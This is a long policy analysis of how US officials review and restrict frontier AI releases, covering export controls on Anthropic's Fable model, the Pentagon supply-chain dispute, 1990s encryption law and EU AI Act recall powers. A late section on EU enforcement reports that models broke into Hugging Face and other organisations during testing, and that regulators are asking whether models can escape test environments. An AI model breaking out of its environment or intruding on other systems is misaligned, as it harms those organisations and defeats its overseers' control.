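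Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who talked to reporters. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that is suing for the text, collected much of this reporting in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). According to Axios, a covered model has advanced capabilities that could endanger national security and is closed, meaning that users can reach it only through its developer. The framework apparently doesn't define either criterion precisely. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it, while officials from several parts of the administration examined it.

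The company's employees would also have only restricted access during the review. The order mentions precautions against insiders, but they seem meant mainly to protect the developer while the government holds its model. Developers use their newest models in their own research, so if a strict rule kept employees from using them, a company could lose up to a month of that work. It is unclear whether officials have ever enforced the restriction.

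*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), describes the threshold slightly differently, as state-of-the-art performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. This is closer to the order than a general test of danger to national security. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They also thought a company and the White House could disagree about whether a model qualified.

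The exemption for open-weight models is the best-supported part of the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three people familiar with the policy in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Ramkumar reported an exemption for open models made by American companies. Gao adds that presidential advisers told companies the exemption would hold for now.

The order does not include this exemption and bases coverage only on what a model can do. The exemption seems backwards for security, since open models are the ones no government can recall. The practical case for it is that open models were less capable than the best closed ones in August, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, and that the administration did not want to slow American companies competing with cheap Chinese models. The first reason will no longer apply if open models catch up.

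### The demands for publication

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and there is a decent case for that. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass, and a good test of hacking skill might be useful to hackers. Those reasons don't explain why the public can't read the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners. The White House has not claimed that those parts are classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark Protect Democracy quotes in its court filing.

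The government faced pressure from several groups to publish the framework. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluated models and what had justified the export controls on Anthropic. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's text in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews.

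On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. None had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then quickly released 132 pages, with nearly all of the substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages revealed little more than that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussion.

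The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News asked about it, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The framework is not known to have been published between then and early December. Officials could have revised it in that time without outsiders noticing, since there is no public original to compare.

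The administration's other steps have been more public. At the end of September, after a roundtable with the president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as a decision to stick with self-regulation. In early October, a new presidential task force on "super intelligence" took on the job of reconciling what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". These divisions make it harder to predict how officials will use a framework that gives them so much discretion.

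### Whether a voluntary review can be licensing

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that the scheme is licensing in practice. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together they do, because the government has shown developers what happens if they refuse, developers now wait for its approval, and they do not know the standards they must meet.

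The evidence for the first premise is the directive of 12 June. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Four days later, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Executives seem to have drawn the same lesson. Ramkumar reports that they told the Wall Street Journal it would be risky to skip the voluntary review, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

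But Anthropic had not refused a review. The framework did not exist in June, and US government staff had tested Fable's safeguards before launch. The directive showed what happens when officials decide that a model is dangerous, and that earlier cooperation may not help. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is a better example of punishment for refusal. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after they disagreed over how the military could use the company's models. Together, the two episodes gave developers good reason to fear saying no. They don't prove that officials intended the June directive as a threat, and the Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

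GPT-5.6 is by far the best evidence for the second premise. Altman announced as "bad news" that the model would launch in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on", so OpenAI probably would not have chosen such a narrow release by itself. In July, an official again denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. This denial is no easier to reconcile with the handling of GPT-5.6.

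A more serious objection is that early access is ordinary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testers examine major models before release since 2024, long before anyone had used export controls on a model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, a concern that would make little sense if the order created a licensing system. Senator Mark Warner also seems to regard the order as voluntary. He has introduced a bill to replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, which would have little point if the review were already compulsory.

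Companies also benefit from taking part. They may learn about dangerous flaws before their customers do, and a government that has examined a model may be less likely to panic about it later. The Congressional Research Service mentions closer collaboration on security as a benefit, but adds that companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

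The objection is right about access, but giving officials access to a model is different from delaying its launch until they finish with it. Under the older agreements, companies gave the government access to models but still decided when to release them. OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 until officials were done. A company could take part in a 30-day review under the order on either basis, and the text doesn't indicate which. The important question is whether a developer that disliked the government's conclusions would feel free to launch anyway.

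The third premise is only partly true. The largest developers have seen the framework, and the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". These companies probably know the procedure quite well. They may not know what result is good enough, because the reported threshold is vague, and smaller developers know even less.

The argument also depends less on this premise than on the other two. Licensing doesn't require secrecy, since a city that publishes exact rules for taxi licences is still licensing taxis. But secrecy makes licensing worse, because a company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen or show that officials applied it unfairly.

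The dates weaken the argument more than any of these objections. The directive to Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview both came before the framework existed. They show that the administration, while improvising in June and early July, ran something that can fairly be called "de facto licensing". They are weaker evidence about the reviews it has carried out since August. Only one of those reviews, of GPT-6 Astra, has a public account, and it ended with officials requesting no changes. It is plausible that the framework itself also amounts to de facto licensing, but that suspicion rests mainly on companies' memory of June.

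### Favouritism and demands about content

Critics on both sides of American politics fear what officials could do with so much unexplained discretion, whether or not the scheme counts as licensing. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raised this concern on 7 May, when the order was still a rumour. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warns that a government standing between a company and its revenue can ask for almost anything. It might first ask for proof that a model won't help build cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask the company why its model disagrees with federal policy.

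Loesel's example is China, where a requirement to register algorithms grew into a system in which regulators withhold approval until a model fits "core socialist values". The comparison is limited because Chinese regulators had formal powers and no independent courts to restrain them, while an American company could use the First Amendment to challenge a demand about its model's output. But the company would have to be willing to sue the officials reviewing its next model, and it might decide that making a small change to the model was easier.

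Loesel preferred to keep the existing voluntary tests at CAISI, with companies sharing significant new models a few weeks before release, which is close to the order's timetable. The main differences from the order are that a civilian body would do the testing and officials would not help choose the first customers.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress also fears secret demands about content, and points out that the president has already issued an order against "woke AI". It warns of favouritism too. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has a record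 of setting companies against each other for favourable treatment, and of retaliating against AI companies that limit the use of their technology.

The second example is more worrying because a delay is expensive for a developer and easy for officials to justify on security grounds. In the first example, a few weeks with a new model would probably not decide an election, and party committees would stand out in a scheme meant for banks and power companies.

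Favouritism need not involve threats. Just Security's analysis predicts that the leading companies will be comfortable with the arrangement, because they can help write the rules and then benefit from being trusted partners. The law firm A&O Shearman, which the analysis cites, noted that the order has no criteria for choosing those partners and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. That is sensible advice to a client, and it shows how a system without criteria rewards companies with good contacts in Washington.

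No public evidence shows that officials have used the reviews to demand changes in a model's political slant or to reward a friendly company. Anthropic, the company with the worst relations with the administration, has released a successor to Fable 5 without known obstruction. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders have little chance of spotting such abuse. The trusted partners' names and the reasons for choosing them are secret, and a company that gave in to an improper demand would have its own reasons to keep quiet. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The secrecy also hurts honest officials, who can't show that they delayed a model for a good reason.

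## Legal powers to hold back a model, and the precedent of encryption

No federal statute gives American officials a general power to forbid the release of an AI model. To hold one back, they have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as exports, wartime production, foreign emergencies or government purchasing. Only export control has taken a frontier model off the market, and it is doubtful whether export law covers that use.

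### Export control and access to a running model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the bureau this authority, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. A controlled item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The bureau lists many items by type, but it can also control an item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

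An export can happen entirely within the United States. If a company in Chicago shows controlled source code to a French engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the rules treat this as an export to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The directive of 12 June could therefore cover Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

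The bureau usually changes its rules by publishing them, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out. The June directive was another one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it gave two legal grounds:

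- section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is much narrower than the letter. It could justify cutting off a customer with links to Russian military intelligence, but the letter also applied to a lawyer in Canada. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The first ground is broader, and Cremean (2026) reads section 4817(b) as authority to extend American export jurisdiction into other countries. Neither ground settles whether using a model counts as receiving an export.

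A rule about model weights would be the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology itself. The Biden administration put controls on some weights in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May. But Fable's weights never left the servers it ran on, and customers only sent prompts and got answers back. A rule about weights alone would have affected few people besides Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to fix the flaw.

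Commerce went further and treated access to the running model as an export. It had previously said, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology changes hands. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website, and cloud companies have relied on them ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. The bill may have been meant only to remove doubt, but it suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power.

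Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories do this. If a foreign rival can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, access to the model may amount to a transfer. The essay objects that the bureau does not treat potential access to technology as a release of it. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering. An expert can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison supports Anthropic's side but isn't conclusive, because distillation may give a rival far more of what it wants than reverse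 engineering would.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Working code for a cyberattack, for instance, might count as information necessary to use an item that the Regulations already cover. This is probably the government's best argument for a narrow rule, but it doesn't fit the June letter well, which named the models rather than any kind of answer. Someone in Toronto who asked Fable to summarise a lease received nothing dangerous. To justify banning that use too, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate harmless answers from dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

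Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, stresses that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and considers a frontier model the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to include models in the controls, but it is less helpful in deciding what the present rules mean by "export".

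No court is known to have ruled on export controls over an AI model. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, an approach the law firm HSF Kramer recommends because it may be quicker than litigation. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. A week after the suit, Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce lifted the restriction without giving up its claim to the power, so it could issue a similar directive at any time.

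The next letter might have a smaller effect. Fable became unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect that information. A developer that can check nationality could obey the same order and keep its American customers. It would still lose its foreign revenue, but officials could no longer use export law to withdraw a model from everyone.

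### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government obtain things. It lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers' and to supply information about their industry. Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on the power to require information.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions on military use, which would force a developer to provide more access. The Act could conceivably also hold a model back, because it lets the president allocate scarce goods and services. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country. Copies of a model are not scarce, but the computing power to run it is, and this had worried officials when they made the Mythos request. They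 might therefore argue that the government needs the capacity more than new customers do. That would be a strained use of the Act, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that needs little computing power to run.

Emergency economic powers fit somewhat better than export controls. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block many dealings with foreigners. The Treasury has already used the Act to stop some cloud services to Russia, so it matters less whether access to a model counts as an "export". But the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers fall under that exception. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of Commerce's letter to a single company. Like export controls, the Act targets foreign dealings and gives officials no obvious way to stop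 an American from using an American model at home.

### The supply chain dispute

The government can also pressure a developer as its customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply, and it refused.

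On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and an order on 6 March gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the department used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

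Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin read it as covering covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. She also concluded that the stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. An official wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, while also negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, a denial of due process and several breaches of administrative law. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do business with Anthropic.

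On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations pointed to different threats. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might make them a "risk".

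Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot make those contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

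Although neither ruling is about releasing a model to the public, the dispute matters for releases because the penalty was large enough to influence a company's other decisions. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same court would have heard any appeal in Legion's export case, which was filed in Washington.

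### Limits on these powers

Officials need authority from a statute or the Constitution to give orders to a private company. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. This rule also offers the most promising way to challenge the June letter, because if using Fable is not an export, the Export Control Reform Act gave Commerce no power to require a licence for it. The president has more freedom when the government is only deciding what to buy. Judge Lin, who accepted most of Anthropic's arguments, rejected its claim that Trump had no authority at all to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

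The Administrative Procedure Act usually gives companies a second defence, because it lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that skipped required steps. This helped Anthropic a great deal in California. But Congress exempted export control from most of the Act, including the sections on judicial review. A developer that receives a Commerce letter therefore has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they misjudged the evidence.

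One constitutional argument is due process. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it, since nothing was urgent. In June the company had only 90 minutes to comply, but officials could argue urgency much more convincingly for a jailbreak in a model that millions of people were using than for a contract dispute.

The other main constitutional argument is that holding back a model is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said national security was at stake. When a law requires permission to speak, courts generally expect clear standards, a quick decision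 and prompt access to a judge.

This is hard to apply to an AI model because it isn't obvious who is speaking. A developer could argue that a model's output expresses the developer's choices about what to answer and how. Users could claim a right to receive information. The government would reply that it is restricting what a product can do, such as break into a computer, and not any idea. If a court agreed, it would probably apply a test that is easier for the government to meet. Anthropic's victory in California does little to settle this, since Lin held that the government had punished the company's public criticism, not that Claude's output was protected speech. Courts have dealt with the question more directly for ordinary software, in a long fight over encryption.

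### The encryption controls of the 1990s

At the start of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

From 1992 companies could fairly easily export products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was too few to be safe. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Many Americans also used the weaker version because it was easier to get.

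The controls had already failed to contain the code. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, but they closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not restrict printed books, so people could take the book abroad, scan it and rebuild the program.

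The main court case began with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, and the department said he did. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. After President Clinton moved encryption licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, the judge reached the same result on the new rules.

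On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over licences. Officials were supposed to decide within 90 days, but there was no deadline if they referred an application to the president. Applicants also had no proper way to challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code is mainly a way of making a computer do something, and so is closer to conduct than to speech.

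That ruling never became a lasting precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The same month, the Clinton administration announced that it would relax the controls. New rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in all but seven countries, after a technical review. People who posted source code online for anyone to use only had to notify the government. The larger panel never decided the case, and a judge dismissed what was left of it in 2003. In a separate case in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful.

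Bernstein's partial victory added to the pressure for change, but commercial pressure probably mattered more. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American companies complained that they were losing customers over a rule that no longer kept anything secret. The restrictions were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which software still supported after the rules changed.

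The government changed the rule before a final judgment in the case, as it did with Fable, and avoided a binding decision on its power. It later did the same with files for 3-D printed guns. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, officials argued that the court had nothing left to decide because the arms export rules no longer covered the files. A restriction on a model that lasts only a few weeks will almost always end before the courts reach a final judgment on it.

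### How closely models resemble encryption

The encryption controls failed to contain PGP because anyone could copy it. The whole program was small enough to print, and every copy worked as well as the original. Controls on a model like Fable may not fail in the same way, because customers get only its answers, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control. Distillation can reproduce some of the model's abilities, but it takes effort and produces only an imitation. Open-weight models are much closer to PGP, since anyone who downloads the weights can copy them.

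Frontier models also differ from encryption software in the hardware they need. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips to serve many customers and far more to train, so even a thief with a copy of the weights would need expensive equipment. The United States already restricts exports of the best chips. No comparable bottleneck existed in the 1990s, because computers that could run encryption were on sale everywhere.

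Nobody could recall PGP after its release, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off within hours. This makes export control a much stronger tool against a closed model than it was against encryption. It also makes mistakes easier to reverse, which may tempt officials to act on weaker evidence. But switching off a model does not take back what people have already learned from it, so an attacker who had used Fable to find a flaw before the shutdown would still know about that flaw afterward.

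The encryption rules were clearer than the June letter, because a software company could tell from the length of its key whether it needed a licence. AI developers have no similar public measure of dangerous cyber skill. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control based on technical parameters, using a category of its export list meant for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know what the threshold was, although cyber skill is much harder to measure than key length.

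The free-speech argument also applies better to some AI developers than to others. Bernstein was a scientist who wanted to publish his work, and someone who posts model weights for others to study is in a similar position. Even that person might lose, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a cryptographer reads source code. A company that sells access to a closed model publishes no code, so it would have to rely on the less tested claim that the model's answers are speech. The government's legal position is therefore probably strongest against closed models, which are also the ones it can switch off.

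## Binding rules in the European Union, California and New York

U.S. federal officials who want to hold back a model have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union, California and New York have each passed rules specifically for the most powerful models. All three require developers to manage serious risks and report on them, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Only the European law lets officials take a model off the market.

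### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). American developers must therefore follow it to serve European customers.

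The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this broadly as a risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society at scale.

Nobody can directly measure whether a model has high-impact capabilities, so the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model should not get the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

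The European threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. A computing cluster of the size described in that order would pass it in about 28 hours at full speed. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is subject to the strictest European rules but is not covered by California's law.

### What developers must do in Europe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

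- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. President Trump's June order, by comparison, uses only cyber capabilities to select models for review.

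These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). This extra time will matter less as developers replace their leading models, which they do quickly.

The Act leaves many details unspecified, such as how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. The developer must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

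Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of it. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does. Signing the code doesn't create an automatic presumption of compliance under EU law.

### The power to recall a model

For the first year, the Commission could only encourage developers to comply. Since 2 August 2026, four articles of the Act have allowed it to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

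Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it can make any safety commitments the company offers binding.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, which gives officials more discretion, though a court might well expect comparable evidence for the harsher measure.

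Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act provides for evaluations when a developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It doesn't require developers to submit every model and wait for a result before launch.

A European recall would also differ from the directive that made Fable 5 unavailable. Anthropic would know which article the Commission was using and could challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. The order would cover only the European market, so the company could keep serving customers elsewhere. It can also estimate a user's location much more easily than their nationality. But the Commission could act against a model over any of the systemic risks in the Act, whether or not using the model counts as an export.

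### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's first steps were cautious. On 31 July, two days before its powers began, it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had got into three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post, 高 reports.

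The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Although each was titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler did not find them simple. The requests indicated that officials expected companies to have already determined whether their models posed systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed a European representative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

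Not every developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, explained that officials had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The Commission's public tone became harsher on 11 September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. However, Regnier was answering a journalist's question about the Commission's powers, and did not announce a recall or name a model that might face one.

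By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the same report. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Officials wanted to know, for instance, whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot break out of. At that point the Commission was still collecting information, several steps short of a fine or a recall.

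The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the two incidents under investigation. The Commission's best reply is probably in Article 55. The text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before a launch were exempt. But the exemption is explicit, and a company could answer that Article 55 applies only once it has put the model on the market.

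If the lawyers are right, the EU can recall a model that causes problems for customers but has little authority when an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory. Incidents of the second kind prompted the EU's first investigation.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), although Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. It has added a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a lead scientific adviser on testing. The Commission still depends heavily on developers' cooperation, and it had to wait months for access to Mythos.

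### Delay and simplification in Brussels

While these powers were taking effect, the EU was loosening other parts of the same law. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in recruitment, by 16 months to December 2027. Similar rules for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

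Those delays are good evidence that regulation is not tightening everywhere, but they do not cover frontier models as such. The amendments left the articles on systemic risk, recalls and fines for model providers unchanged, and Steptoe confirms that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

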